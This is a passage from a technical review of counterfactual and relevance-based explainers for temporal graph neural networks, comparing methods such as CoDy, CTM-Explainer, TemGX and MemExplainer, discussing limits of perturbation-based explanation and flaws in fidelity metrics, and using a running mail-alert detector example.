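Even the best method often fails to find a counterfactual explanation. With the spatio-temporal policy, CoDy changed the label for 20% of correct predictions about messages, 44% in the forums and 18% on Wikipedia. For incorrect predictions, the rates were 41%, 36% and 53%, respectively. CoDy therefore returned a fallback for most targets. The explanations were short, containing 4% to 8% of the candidate events, or at most about five out of 64.

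Qu and colleagues think incorrect predictions are easier to change because the model has misinterpreted part of the past, whereas most of the history supports a correct prediction. Another possible reason is that the model is less confident when it is wrong, so a smaller change in the logit is enough to flip the prediction. If the pattern carries over to detectors, an analyst would get a true counterfactual explanation more often for a false alarm than for a real attack. That would help more with dismissing alerts than with investigating them.

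CoDy's advantage over GreeDy is weaker with TGAT. Under the spatio-temporal policy, CoDy has a higher flip rate than GreeDy in two of the six settings, the same rate in one and a lower rate in three. For correct predictions about messages, GreeDy changed the label in 38% of cases and CoDy in 32%. Qu and colleagues suspected poorly chosen parameters, since they had not tuned any. CoDy's results there improved when they gave more weight to the score ($\alpha$ = 3/4) and when they raised the number of candidates from 64 to 96. Lowering the number to 48 made the results worse, so some explanations evidently involve events outside the pool.

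More iterations help too, but slowly. In a test with up to 1,200 iterations, CoDy needed close to 1,000 to overtake GreeDy with the spatio-temporal policy and close to 1,200 with the temporal one. (The text says this was on Wikipedia, but the only TGN setting in which GreeDy led was correct predictions in the forums.)

### Learning which events to remove

CoDy starts a new search for every prediction. In *Generating Counterfactual Temporal Motifs*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead train a network to pick the events. Their method, CTM-Explainer, came out in January 2026, after Qu and colleagues had first released CoDy in 2024 and published the final version at the ICML conference in 2025. CTM-Explainer is therefore not the first post-hoc counterfactual explainer for temporal graph neural networks, although Zhao, Xu and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, it is.

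CTM-Explainer uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its choices. It builds an explanation of a fixed size by choosing one event at a time from those within two steps and two timestamps of the target. A small network takes the events chosen so far as input and gives each remaining candidate a probability of being chosen next. The reward measures how much the model's output changes when the new event is removed in addition to those already chosen. The definition of an explanation also allows adding invented events, but all the measured results come from removals.

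The stated goal is to lower the probability of the original label as much as possible, provided that the label changes. The reward doesn't quite match this goal, because it is a divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, and is positive whichever way the prediction moves. On the outgoing mail, removing the logon gives a reward of 0.17, removing the approval e4 gives 0.02 and removing anything else gives 0. Once the logon is gone, removing the approval gives 0.08 and removing any other event still gives 0. A policy that followed these rewards exactly would therefore choose e4 second, even though removing it makes the alert stronger. Its two-event explanation would be {e1, e4}, which leaves a logit of 2.

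Zhao and colleagues treat the divergence as equal to the rise in the model's uncertainty, but the two can even have different signs. Removing the approval from the full history makes the detector more certain, so a reward based on the rise in uncertainty would be negative. Neither measure would lead a step-by-step policy to {e3, e5}, because removing only one opening earns no reward under either. A network trained on many targets might still learn that repeated events belong together.

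Zhao and colleagues compared CTM-Explainer with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and T-GNNExplainer on five datasets, using both TGN and TGAT. All three baselines look for factual explanations, and the tests didn't include CoDy or GreeDy. CTM-Explainer had the largest drop in the model's score in eight of the ten settings and the best area under the curve in seven. In the other two settings, the simulated datasets with TGN, T-GNNExplainer had larger drops. For TGN on Reddit, CTM-Explainer's largest drop was 5.09, compared with 3.47 for T-GNNExplainer. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the label changed, so it's unclear how many of these explanations were counterfactual.

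An ablation casts doubt on how much training the policy network contributes. With random weights, the largest drop for TGN was 3.05 instead of 3.07 on Wikipedia, and 5.07 instead of 5.09 on Reddit. On Reddit with TGAT, the untrained version had the better area under the curve. One likely reason for the similar drops is that the largest drop can come from any explanation size up to 95% of the candidates. With 20 candidates, a method that removes 19 of them will get nearly the same result whatever order it removes them in. Training made a clearer difference on the simulated data, where the largest drop for TGAT on the second dataset rose from 6.37 to 8.47.

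Speed is the stronger argument for CTM-Explainer. It explained 800 predictions of TGN on Wikipedia in 112 seconds, while T-GNNExplainer took 17,002 seconds, or about 21 seconds per prediction. Across all ten settings, CTM-Explainer was between 42 and 152 times faster.

### Replacing the search with an influence score

TemGX scores candidate events by their structural influence on the target and lowers the scores of older events (Lu, Che and colleagues, 2026, *Training-Free Counterfactual Explanation for Temporal Graph Model Inference*). It then picks a small set with a high total score, without a trained explainer or a tree search. Lu, Che and colleagues prove guarantees about how high that total will be.

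According to a summary of the paper on the site Paper Notes, TemGX selects nodes, such as a file or a machine, rather than single events. It scores each node by multiplying three factors: how much the model's output probability changes when events on the paths from the node to the target are deleted, a distance based on the embeddings of the two nodes, and a decay factor $e^{-\lambda(t-t')}$ for something that happened at time $t'$. TemGX adds the node with the highest score, runs the model to check whether removing the selected structure changes the prediction, and repeats. Once it reaches its limit of $k$ nodes, it swaps one out if a new candidate would raise the total.

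According to the summary, the total score is at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest score that any set of $k$ nodes could reach. This kind of guarantee depends on diminishing returns, which means that adding a node to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller one. The influence score has this property, but the model's actual response may not. On the outgoing mail, removing e5 lowers the logit by 0 if e3 is still there and by 4 if e3 is gone, so the returns increase. The guarantee therefore applies to the influence score and not to the change in the prediction. A set with 63% of the best score may not cancel the alert, and if it does, a smaller set might too. Only the separate check with the model can show that the alert disappears.

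In the mail example, the score and the check can give different results. If the score is based on the effects of deleting single events, the sensitive file gets 0, because deleting either opening alone changes nothing, while the colleague's machine gets a positive score. Yet removing the file as a node would delete both openings and cancel the alert. Choosing nodes helps here only if TemGX checks a candidate with a score of 0. The analyst would also not learn which of the file's events mattered, as with GNNExplainer's single mask entry for each pair of nodes.

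According to the summary, TemGX has higher fidelity than CoDy. On student messages, TemGX scores 0.468 and CoDy 0.394 with TGN, and 0.415 and 0.382 with TGAT. On Wikipedia with TGN, the scores are 0.262 and 0.219. With TGN, TemGX took 8.2 seconds per explanation on student messages and 12.5 seconds on Wikipedia, while CoDy took 35 and 125 seconds. Part of that gap may arise because CoDy keeps searching after its first success. The paper has no ablation of the three parts of the score, according to the summary, so it is unclear whether the embedding distance and the decay factor improve on using the effects of deletion alone.

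## What can removing events not reveal about the model?

Masking, T-GNNExplainer and CoDy all learn about a model by changing its input and reading its output. If two networks gave the same output under every change an explainer can make, the explainer would have to explain both the same way, even if they worked differently inside. *Limitations of Perturbation-based Explanation Methods for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (Vu and Thai, 2023) proves that such pairs exist. It gives separate proofs for explainers that remove edges, explainers that change the inputs at nodes, and explainers that do both.

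The networks in these proofs run on a fixed graph whose nodes receive new inputs at every time step, like sensors on a road network. The explainer therefore removes edges rather than single events, and removing an edge affects all time steps at once.

### Two models that no removal can tell apart

Showing that an explanation is wrong requires a correct one to compare it with. For this, Vu and Thai use a dynamic Bayesian network, a Bayesian network with a copy of each variable for every time step. Each variable stands for the messages that one node sends. The Bayesian network counts as the correct explanation $I(\Phi)$ of a graph neural network $\Phi$ if every independence it implies holds for the messages in $\Phi$ and it has no unnecessary links.

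A proof then needs two networks, $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$, that meet two conditions. Every explainer $g$ in the class must return the same result for both on all allowed inputs $X$, and the correct explanations must differ for at least one of those inputs:

$$g(\Phi_1(X)) = g(\Phi_2(X)), \qquad I(\Phi_1(X)) \neq I(\Phi_2(X))$$

Whatever the explainer returns is then wrong for at least one of the two networks.

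For edge removal, the graph is a line of three nodes, 1–2–3. The task is to output, at node 1, the largest positive input that nodes 2 and 3 have received so far. Both networks have two layers, so information from node 3 can reach node 1 through node 2. A node holding the value $h_j$ sends the message

$$m_j = \max(0,\; h_j - s_j)$$

where $s_j$ is a constant that training could produce. With $s_j = 0$ the value passes through unchanged. With $s_j = K$, nothing passes as long as the value is at most $K$. Node 3 has $s_3 = 0$ in the first network and $s_3 = K$ in the second, so it is active in one and silent in the other.

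Suppose node 2 receives 5 and node 3 receives 3, with no earlier inputs. In the first layer of the first network, node 2 sends 5 to node 1 and node 3 sends 3 to node 2. In the second layer, node 2 passes the 3 on. Node 1 compares the two values and outputs 5. In the second network, node 1 receives only the 5 and outputs that. (The formula Vu and Thai print for a maximum of three numbers is wrong, since it turns 5, 3 and 0 into 6. Comparing two numbers at a time repairs it.)

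| Edges kept | Output if node 3 is active | Output if node 3 is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 2–3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1–2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2–3 | 0 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 0 |

The outputs match in every row, and they match whenever node 2's input is larger than node 3's. Removing several edges together doesn't help here, although removing both openings of the sensitive file did reveal the redundancy in the outgoing-mail example. Only cutting the edge 1–2 removes node 2's contribution, and that also blocks node 3's message.

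Changing an input would show that the two networks differ. If node 3 received 7, the first network would output 7 and the second would still output 5.

### Changing inputs, or inputs and edges together

Explainers that change only inputs have a different limitation: they can't always tell which node carried a message. In this proof, two networks run on four nodes that form a square, and node 1 has to output the largest input so far at the opposite corner, node 3. One network sends the value through node 2 and the other through node 4. Their outputs are the same for all inputs up to $K$, so an explainer that changes only inputs has to treat nodes 2 and 4 alike. It will either name one node too many or miss the one that carried the message. Removing edges would distinguish the networks here, because cutting the edge between nodes 1 and 2 blocks the message only in the first network.

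The combined proof uses the three-node line again, but now node 1 must output the largest input node 3 has received so far. In one network, node 1 stores the running maximum, while in the other, node 3 stores it and passes it on at each step. If node 3 receives 7 and then 4, both networks output 7 at the second step. Removing either edge makes both output 0, whatever the inputs are.

Vu and Thai point out a way around this last result. If an explainer could remove an edge at only the second step, the network with the maximum stored at node 1 would still output 7, while the other would output 0. Explainers for event graphs already work this way, because each interaction has its own timestamp and they can remove it while keeping earlier ones. The combined proof therefore doesn't directly apply to T-GNNExplainer or CoDy.

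A related ambiguity remains on event graphs. In a network like TGN, an event updates the memories of both its nodes. Deleting the event removes both updates, so the output alone may not show which one the network used. That would matter to someone debugging the network, but it matters little to an analyst who wants to know which events led to an alert.

### How much the proofs rule out

The proofs set a high standard by requiring an explanation to reproduce the paths that messages take inside the network. In the edge-removal example, node 3's input of 3 made no difference to the output of either network. Keeping only edge 1–2 preserves the output, and removing it changes the output, so edge removal gives the right answer for both networks by the definitions of factual and counterfactual explanations used so far. It fails only if the explanation must also include a message that arrived but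 lost the comparison.

The theorems also depend on the limit $K$ on the inputs. They show that for any $K$ some network defeats the explainer, but not that a single network does so for every $K$. An input above $K$ would get past the silent node's threshold. Vu and Thai reply that $K$ can be arbitrarily large in a trained network and that explainers usually give little weight to large changes.

Existence proofs can't show how often the problem occurs in practice, so that part of the argument depends on the experiments. In the first experiment, one node in a ring of six is active, and a two-layer network has to pass the signal to the nodes two steps away, with only one path to each that is short enough. Vu and Thai compared GNNExplainer with a naive method that ranks edges by how much the output depends on them.

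| Method | Relevant edges found | Irrelevant edges included | Relevant nodes found | Irrelevant nodes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive edge removal | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GNNExplainer, changing nodes | 100% | 50% | 61% | 39% |
| GNNExplainer, changing nodes and edges | 50% | 25% | 58% | 42% |

The second row fits the theorem about changing inputs, but the third needs another explanation. The naive method's perfect score there shows that edge removal provides all the information needed, so GNNExplainer's failure to use it is a weakness of its optimisation rather than a limit on what perturbation can reveal.

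To test the combined result in the second experiment, Vu and Thai trained network layers separately and assembled them into pairs of networks whose outputs always agreed. On a ring of six nodes, one network carried information from the past through a single node and the other through the whole graph. In similar pairs built on traffic data from Shenzhen and Los Angeles, the internal signals again differed in how many nodes were involved and in the size of the values.

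This shows that trained parts can produce such pairs on real data. But Vu and Thai assembled the networks to have identical outputs, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training would produce such pairs. Their abstract nevertheless says that failures "can occur frequently."

### What stays behind in memory

An event that an explainer deletes from TGN's attention layer can still affect the score through node memory until the explainer also rebuilds the memories without it.

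Suppose the detector in the mail example attends to the last three events and gets information about the logon e1 only through the account's memory. An explainer that doesn't rebuild the memory can delete e1 and still get a logit of 3, so the logon looks irrelevant. If it rebuilt the memory without e1, the logit would fall to 1. The same mistake can make an explanation look more complete than it is, because even when the explainer keeps only e3, the stored trace of the logon still raises the score.

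Rebuilding the memories solves this, but how long it takes depends on what the explainer is testing. It has to replay only a few events to check whether they are enough on their own, but to check what happens without them, it has to replay all the others, or at least those after the first removed event. Xiong and colleagues estimate that one pass through a record of 468,558 political events takes about a minute. Occlusion, which needs one pass for each event, would take about 325 days.

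### Tracing memory back to events

One alternative is to run the model once and trace its output backwards. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks*, a different team from the one behind Trace2Vec, do this with MemExplainer. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the logit and divides it among the inputs of each neuron in proportion to what they contributed. If the neuron has relevance $R$, its input $h_i$ with weight $w_i$ receives

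$$R_i = \frac{h_i w_i}{\sum_j h_j w_j}\, R$$

The shares always add up to $R$, so no relevance appears or disappears on the way back.

MemExplainer first traces the logit back through the decoder and the embedding layers, assigning part of it to the features and timing of recent events and the rest to the nodes' memories. It then goes back to the latest event that updated each memory and divides that memory's relevance among the event, the node's own earlier memory, and the other node's earlier memory. It repeats this step for the two earlier memories, producing a tree that reaches further into the past.

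In a worked example by Liu and colleagues, one such update divides 10 units of relevance. The node's own earlier memory gets 7.70, the other node's memory 1.18, and the event 1.12, so most of the relevance moves on to older events.

With the full tree, the contributions of all events add up to the logit. But in the experiments, the tree stops at a depth of five, and the algorithm does not assign the relevance still in the memories at that point to any event. If every update split relevance as in the worked example, about half of the memory's relevance would remain unassigned. A deeper tree takes more computation because each update adds two branches, although a depth of ten still took at most six seconds.

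MemExplainer chooses an explanation by looking for a set of events of a given size whose contributions add up to roughly the original logit, rather than simply taking the events with the largest contributions. Keeping that set should give roughly the original probability. This assumes that an event contributes the same amount whether or not other events are present, which is false in the mail example. If tracing credits each opening of the file with 2, half of their joint effect of 4, then keeping only one opening should add 2 to the logit, but it actually adds 4.

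Liu and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets, none of which involves detecting fraud or attacks. Four are for predicting links, three for predicting a property of a node, and two for recognising actions in videos, with the joints of the body as nodes. The table covers the first seven. It gives the average difference between the model's probability on the full history and its probability on an explanation with 6% of the events, where lower is better.

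| Dataset | MemExplainer | Without memory tracing | TempME | T-GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.083 | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.130 |
| Reddit | 0.169 | 0.256 | 0.247 | 0.320 |
| Enron emails | 0.117 | 0.219 | 0.159 | 0.231 |
| Student messages | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.109 | 0.129 |
| Trade between countries | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.077 |
| Users and music genres | 0.113 | 0.118 | 0.117 | 0.119 |
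| Users and Reddit forums | 0.199 | 0.227 | 0.257 | 0.374 |

MemExplainer has the lowest error in every row, but its lead over the next-best explainer isn't statistically significant on Wikipedia or the student messages at this size. The errors also vary a lot between targets. On Wikipedia, their standard deviation is 0.106, which is larger than their average.

The column without memory tracing is the best evidence that memory matters, because only that part of the method is changed. Tracing memory nearly halves the error on the Enron emails but makes almost no difference on the trade data. The gap to T-GNNExplainer is harder to interpret, because that method considers only a sample of the events and, if its search holds the memories fixed, optimises a different quantity from the one in the table.

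Deeper tracing doesn't always help. Shallow trees worked better on the Enron emails and student messages, and on the trade and music data the error fell and then rose as the trees grew. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger number of events to choose from. But extra candidates can't make the best available explanation worse, so either the selection step misses good sets or the estimated contributions are inaccurate.

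### Relevance that passes through an event

MemExplainer scores an event by the relevance that reaches the event's own features and timing. Xiong and colleagues also trace relevance backwards, but they credit an event with all the relevance that passes through the messages it triggers, even relevance that ends at an earlier event. Suppose an infected person meets Ben, who later meets Carla and infects her. The second meeting matters mainly because it carried the effect of the first to Carla. Its own features, such as whether the two wore masks, may receive little relevance even though the meeting was an essential link.

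This rule makes links in a chain easier to find, but several events in the chain can get credit for the same flow of relevance, so their scores no longer divide the output into separate parts.

Xiong and colleagues tested this with a simulated disease among 500 people, five of them infected at the start. Twenty meetings took place at each time step. An infected person passed on the disease with probability 0.1 if both people wore masks and 0.9 otherwise, and nobody recovered. The network predicted whether a given person was infected with 81.6% accuracy, close to the best possible accuracy of roughly 84%. To find the likely routes of infection, Xiong and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times and kept the chains of infection with a probability above 5%. An explanation succeeded if it contained at least one complete chain to the target person.

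The table also includes two measures from their test with planted groups of attackers. Half of the 450 graphs in that test had one group, and half had several. All values are averages over explanations of different sizes, and higher is better in each column.

| Method | Infection: complete chain found | Attackers: drop in probability when events are removed | Attackers: probability when only these events are kept |
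|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance through messages and features | 0.844 | 0.843 | 0.565 |
| Relevance reaching the event's features | 0.563 | 0.845 | 0.206 |
| Occlusion | 0.352 | 0.698 | 0.443 |
| T-GNNExplainer | 0.055 | 0.336 | 0.025 |
| T-GNNExplainer with memory rebuilt | 0.021 | 0.316 | 0.188 |

Counting relevance through messages didn't change the drop when the chosen events were removed, but it nearly tripled the probability when only those events were kept. A chain breaks if any one link is missing, so preserving it requires keeping every link. MemExplainer's rule is closest to the second row, so it may miss such links too, particularly in data like the Enron emails, where events have no features and only their timing can receive credit. Xiong and colleagues didn't test MemExplainer.

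Occlusion did worse on the graphs with several groups of attackers, where one group can trigger the alert without the others. Tracing avoids this problem because it divides up the signals that were present instead of measuring the effect of removing one. In an example with two groups, it marked the events of both as relevant.

The score of a single event can mislead. In one infection chain of three meetings, one meeting received negative relevance. When Xiong and colleagues scored sets of three events jointly, counting only the relevance that passed through all three, the correct chain ranked first with 1.13, ahead of 0.73 for the next set. However, there are far more sets to score than single events.

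The attacker network has no attention layer and computes its answer directly from the memories. The original T-GNNExplainer leaves memories fixed, so it can't affect that answer, and its low scores there are little evidence of how well it searches. The version that rebuilds memory is a fairer test, and it also did badly. But Xiong and colleagues ran it without the trained navigator, reasoning that the navigator only saves time, and experiments by Hamar and colleagues suggest that it can also affect quality.

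The known infection chains are also an imperfect test of faithfulness. A network might predict infection from the number of people someone met, without using the chain, and an explainer that correctly reported this would score zero.

### The price of looking inside

Tracing had a smaller advantage on the political events, where the network had to predict what kind of event would occur between two parties, such as an appeal or an accusation. Removing the events that Xiong and colleagues' method chose lowered the probability by 0.098 on average, compared with 0.003 for a simple gradient method. When the network received only the chosen events, the gradient method did better, with a probability of 0.198 against 0.173.

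In one example, the network predicted a United Nations appeal to Poland's parliament in March 2018. Tracing found Polish protests from more than two months earlier, while T-GNNExplainer chose only events from the previous two days, none of which involved Poland. But four of the ten events that tracing ranked highest, including United Nations statements about Congo and Myanmar, came from 1 January, the first day of the record. These events may have influenced the prediction, or relevance may collect at the start of the record because tracing has no earlier events to pass it on to.

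Both tracing methods need the network's weights and all its intermediate values. An analyst who gets only scores from a vendor's detector can't use either method, but masking and CoDy would still work if the vendor allowed queries with altered histories. Tracing also needs formulas for each type of component. Liu and colleagues derive them for two kinds of embedding layer and two kinds of memory update, and a new design would need new formulas.

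Some of these rules for assigning relevance are conventions. A memory update multiplies stored values by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much gets through. Both methods assign all the relevance to the stored value and none to the gate. If an event mattered because it closed a gate and so preserved an older memory, this rule could assign it too little relevance.

A removal test is easier to interpret than relevance tracing because it shows what the detector would have returned without certain events. An explainer can combine the two by tracing relevance to find a short list of events, then removing them, rebuilding the memories and checking whether the alert disappears. On the political events, the tracing would take about 20 minutes, and each removal test would add another minute.

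## What do fidelity scores measure, and when do they mislead?

Comparisons of explainers mostly use average fidelity scores. For a positive prediction such as an alert, the common factual score is $f(S) - f(H)$, the logit on the explanation alone minus the logit on the full history. Chen and Ying consider an explanation more faithful the more it raises this logit. But an explanation can also raise the logit by leaving out something the model used.

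### Scoring higher than the full history

In the outgoing-mail example, the logon e1 and one opening of the sensitive file, e3, have a signed fidelity score of +1 because they leave out the routine approval e4. Adding e4 reproduces the full history's logit of 3 exactly, but lowers the score to 0. If the explanation may contain three events, adding the web browsing e2 gives a higher score than adding the approval, even though the browsing has no effect on the detector and the approval does.

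For an analyst who wants the strongest case for taking the alert seriously, this is acceptable. It is a poor measure of faithfulness, though, because the approval may be the very thing that would lead the analyst to dismiss the alert. Measures of distance from the original output avoid the problem. Besides the absolute difference in probability, Sussek and Heindorf use a score based on the KL divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. If the model gives the alert a probability of $p$ on the full history and $q$ on the explanation, then

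$$\mathrm{KL} = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

and the score is $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, which equals 1 when the two outputs match and approaches 0 as they move apart.

| Events kept | Logit | Signed fidelity | Difference in probability | $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 0 | −3 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| e3 | 2 | −1 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| e1, e3 | 4 | +1 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| e1, e3, e4 | 3 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

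Errors in signed scores can also cancel out when researchers average them. If one explanation overshoots the original logit by 5 and another falls short by 5, the average is 0, the same as for an explainer that reproduces both outputs exactly.

The choice of score can reverse a ranking. On Wikipedia, T-GNNExplainer led Sussek and Heindorf's comparison on signed logits but came last on both distance measures. It also came first on a fourth score, which compares the output on the explanation with the true label instead of the model's original output. Its explanations apparently pushed the model towards the right answer, but that doesn't mean they show how the model reached its original one.

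### Logits, probabilities and shares

The same change in a logit can change the probability by very different amounts. Raising the logit from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 0.23, while raising it from 7 to 8 raises the probability by 0.0006. An average fidelity of 1.5 on logits therefore can't be converted into an average on probabilities, and it isn't necessarily better than a fidelity of 0.08 measured on probabilities.

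Papers don't always make clear which scale a number is on. Li, Wang and Yan describe the counterfactual score in their tests of GRExplainer as a change in probability, but they report a value of 1.777 for TGN on the MOOC data and an area of −2.308 on Reddit. Like Trace2Vec's fidelity values, these numbers are too far from 0 to be differences between probabilities, so they are presumably logits.

Papers also define sparsity differently. Chen and Ying use the word for the share of events kept, as this report does, while Li, Yang and colleagues, in their survey of static explainers, use it for the share removed. A sparsity of 0.9 therefore means a long explanation under the first definition and a short one under the second. The total from which the share is taken also varies. A tenth of T-GNNExplainer's 25 candidates is two or three events, but a tenth of a neighbourhood with 400 events is 40.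 Li, Wang and Yan allow the share to refer to either edges or nodes.

Even with one convention, equal shares don't make a fair comparison. Li, Yang and colleagues point out that removing half the edges may make no difference to a node with many neighbours and change the prediction completely for a node with few. They propose to turn the plot around. Instead of fixing the size and measuring fidelity, they fix how closely the explanation must reproduce the output and record the smallest explanation that manages it. Closeness here is

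$$\mathrm{EC} = 1 - \frac{|p - q|}{p}$$

which they call explanation confidence. In the mail example, one opening of the file reaches 0.92 and adding the logon raises this to 0.97, so the answer is one event at a required level of 0.9 and two at 0.95. An analyst can use this more easily than an area under a curve. (Li, Yang and colleagues say the value always lies between 0 and 1, but that holds only for two classes. With more, a rise from 0.4 to 0.9 gives −0.25.)

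### What a single number hides

An AUFSC gives the same weight to every explanation size in its range. Suppose one explainer has a fidelity of −2 for explanations with up to a tenth of the candidates and 0.5 for all larger ones, while another has 0.2 at every size. Over the whole range, the first explainer has the larger area, 0.25 compared with 0.20, even though its short explanations, the only ones an analyst is likely to read, are useless.

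Chen and Ying compute their area only up to a sparsity of 0.3, whereas Sussek and Heindorf include all sizes, so explanations that Chen and Ying ignore get more than two thirds of the weight. The shorter range is better for this purpose because an explanation that repeats 80% of the history isn't useful.

Li, Wang and Yan also report a "Best FID+", the highest counterfactual fidelity an explainer reaches at any size. In the mail example, removing the two openings of the file lowers the logit by 4 and cancels the alert. Removing the logon as well lowers it by 6, so the best score goes to a set of three of the five events, even though removing the logon isn't necessary to cancel the alert. On Reddit with TGN, GRExplainer has a higher best score than TempME (0.073 against 0.029) but a far lower area (−2.308 against −0.714).

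GRExplainer's headline result is an improvement of 35,440% on the MOOC data. It scored 1.777 there and the best baseline scored 0.005, so the percentage mostly reflects how close the baseline was to zero. Some of the other reported percentages use a negative baseline. For example, an AUFSC of 0.957 against −0.479 is reported as a gain of 299.8%. If the baseline had done better and scored −0.01, the same calculation would give a larger gain of 9,670%.

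### Histories unlike any in training

When an explainer keeps two events out of several hundred, the detector receives a history that probably never appeared in its training data. Suppose the mail detector had also learned to add 3 to the logit for new accounts, meaning those with fewer than two past events. The employee's account has five, so the alert would not change. But if the explainer kept only the web browsing, the logit would now be 1 and the detector would raise an alert. Browsing would then count as a factual explanation of the original alert, although it played no part in it.

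*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for static graphs. One example is a classifier that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. The correct explanation is often a small chemical group with only two bonds, and no training molecule looks like that. The classifier's output on that group alone is therefore weak evidence about why it classified the whole molecule as it did.

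Zheng and colleagues also construct a case in which the correct explanation gets a bad score. A classifier has to detect whether a large random graph contains a certain ring through all its nodes, and it outputs "no" for any graph with unusually few edges. The ring is the correct explanation, but the classifier outputs "no" both when the ring is removed and when only the ring is kept, because the ring alone has so few edges. The score they examine is the loss from removing the explanation minus the loss from keeping only the explanation, which here is 0. They calculate that a random selection of edges would score higher. That calculation looks wrong, because a random half of the edges would almost never contain the whole ring. But a random selection that leaves out only a handful of edges would nearly always contain the ring and would score above 0, so their conclusion still holds.

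On event graphs with long histories, removing a few events changes the input less than keeping only a few, so unfamiliar inputs should distort counterfactual scores less than factual ones. On the small graphs that Zheng and colleagues tested, both kinds of score did badly.

Fidelity scores also depend on how events are hidden. Sussek and Heindorf ran their comparison once by deleting events and once by replacing each hidden event with an average one. On the MOOC data with TGAT, T-GNNExplainer's signed logit score rose from −1.23 with deletion, the worst of four methods, to 0.77 with replacement, the best. They suggest that the average events preserve some of the structure the model responds to. Neither approach is neutral, because deletion leaves an unusually empty graph and replacement leaves one full of identical events.

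### Robust fidelity

The remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose is to change the graph less. Instead of removing the whole explanation, they remove a random part $R$ of it, with each event going into $R$ with probability $\alpha_1$. Instead of keeping the explanation alone, they keep it together with a random part $Q$ of everything else, with probability $\alpha_2$ for each event. Applied to event graphs, the two scores become

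$$\text{Fid}^{\alpha_1}_{\text{counterfactual}} = f(H) - \mathbb{E}[f(H \setminus R)]$$

$$\text{Fid}^{\alpha_2}_{\text{factual}} = \mathbb{E}[f(S \cup Q)] - f(H)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ these are the ordinary scores. Zheng and colleagues use 0.1 and 0.9, with 50 draws.

To test this, they took graphs with a planted pattern that determines the label and damaged the correct explanation by known amounts, deleting some of its edges and adding irrelevant ones. A good score should fall steadily as the damage grows. The table shows the rank correlation between damage and counterfactual fidelity for two kinds of network, GCN and GIN. A perfect score would have a correlation of −1.

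| Dataset | GCN, ordinary | GCN, robust | GIN, ordinary | GIN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees with rings | 0.229 | −0.990 | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| Trees with grids | 0.095 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Random graphs with two patterns | −0.924 | −1.000 | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| Molecules | −0.190 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

In half of these cases, the ordinary score tended to rise as the explanation got worse. The robust version corrects this in all but one of them. The exception is GIN on trees with grids, where both versions rank the explanations in exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this network generalised poorly. If so, it may not have used the planted pattern, and the score could be right to rank explanations that match the pattern lower.

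Robust fidelity still does not account for an explanation's size, so the full graph gets a perfect score. The score also depends on the settings, and for a GCN on trees with rings, the correlation has the wrong sign once $\alpha_1$ exceeds 0.2.

Redundant events cause a further problem, as the mail example shows. Removing both openings of the file cancels the alert, while removing the logon and one opening does not. Ordinary counterfactual fidelity ranks the pairs correctly, scoring the two openings 4 and the other pair 2. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, both openings disappear together in only 1% of draws, so that pair scores 0.04. The logon disappears in 10% of draws and lowers the logit by 2 each time, so the other pair scores 0.2. In general the scores are $4\alpha_1^2$ and $2\alpha_1$, so the two openings rank higher only if $\alpha_1$ is above 0.5, which would bring back the unfamiliar inputs.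 Gentle removal therefore tends to miss redundant events, as occlusion does.

Other remedies replace the model or the graph. Some researchers retrain the model on reduced inputs before scoring, but the score then describes a different model from the one in use. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists several methods that build a graph around the explanation so that it looks more like the graphs the model was trained on. The paper also proposes training a substitute model that handles partly masked graphs, though this helps only to the extent that the substitute agrees with the original.

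### The timestamp fault in TGAT

In April 2026, Sussek and Heindorf reported a case of a model going wrong on histories with few events. They generated a dataset in which consecutive events were exactly one time step apart, and TGAT had to predict the current time step from a small graph. TGAT receives only the ages of events, not the date, so it should have failed. But it predicted the time step accurately on both training and test data.

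The Event Explainer gave a high Shapley value to an event that linked one of the target nodes to a node with no earlier events. The Feature Explainer then attributed most of that value to the second node's features. Those features were all zeros and could not have carried any information, so the researchers inspected the code.

When a node has fewer past events than the network takes as input, this implementation of TGAT fills the gaps with dummy events whose features and timestamps are all 0. Dummies normally get very low attention scores and so have almost no weight. But attention weights always add up to 1, so if a node has no real past events, all the scores are equally low and three dummies get a weight of 1/3 each. Because their timestamps are 0, the dummies appear as old as the whole record, and the network can use their age to determine the current date.

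Very small explanations leave many nodes with no earlier events. If a two-layer TGAT receives only e3, the first opening of the file, its first layer still has to represent the file at the time of e3. The explainer has deleted the file's earlier events, so the network reads dummies instead, and its score for e3 depends partly on how long ago the record began.

This would explain a sharp drop in fidelity that Sussek and Heindorf found for all explainers at very small sizes, followed by a recovery as more nodes regained some history. The drop vanished when they replaced events with average ones instead of deleting them, and it didn't occur in models with one layer. Both observations fit the fault, but would also fit another problem with empty neighbourhoods. Correcting the code and redrawing the curves would show whether the fault caused the drop.

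Chen and Ying saw the same dip in 2023 and attributed it to the model, concluding that TGAT prioritizes a narrow set of events, perhaps 1% of the history, while TGN relies on a wider range. If their version of TGAT contained the same fault, their conclusion may reflect the effect of the dummy events. The dip also occurs in the short explanations that matter most to an analyst, so earlier comparisons of explainers on TGAT may be least reliable for those explanations.

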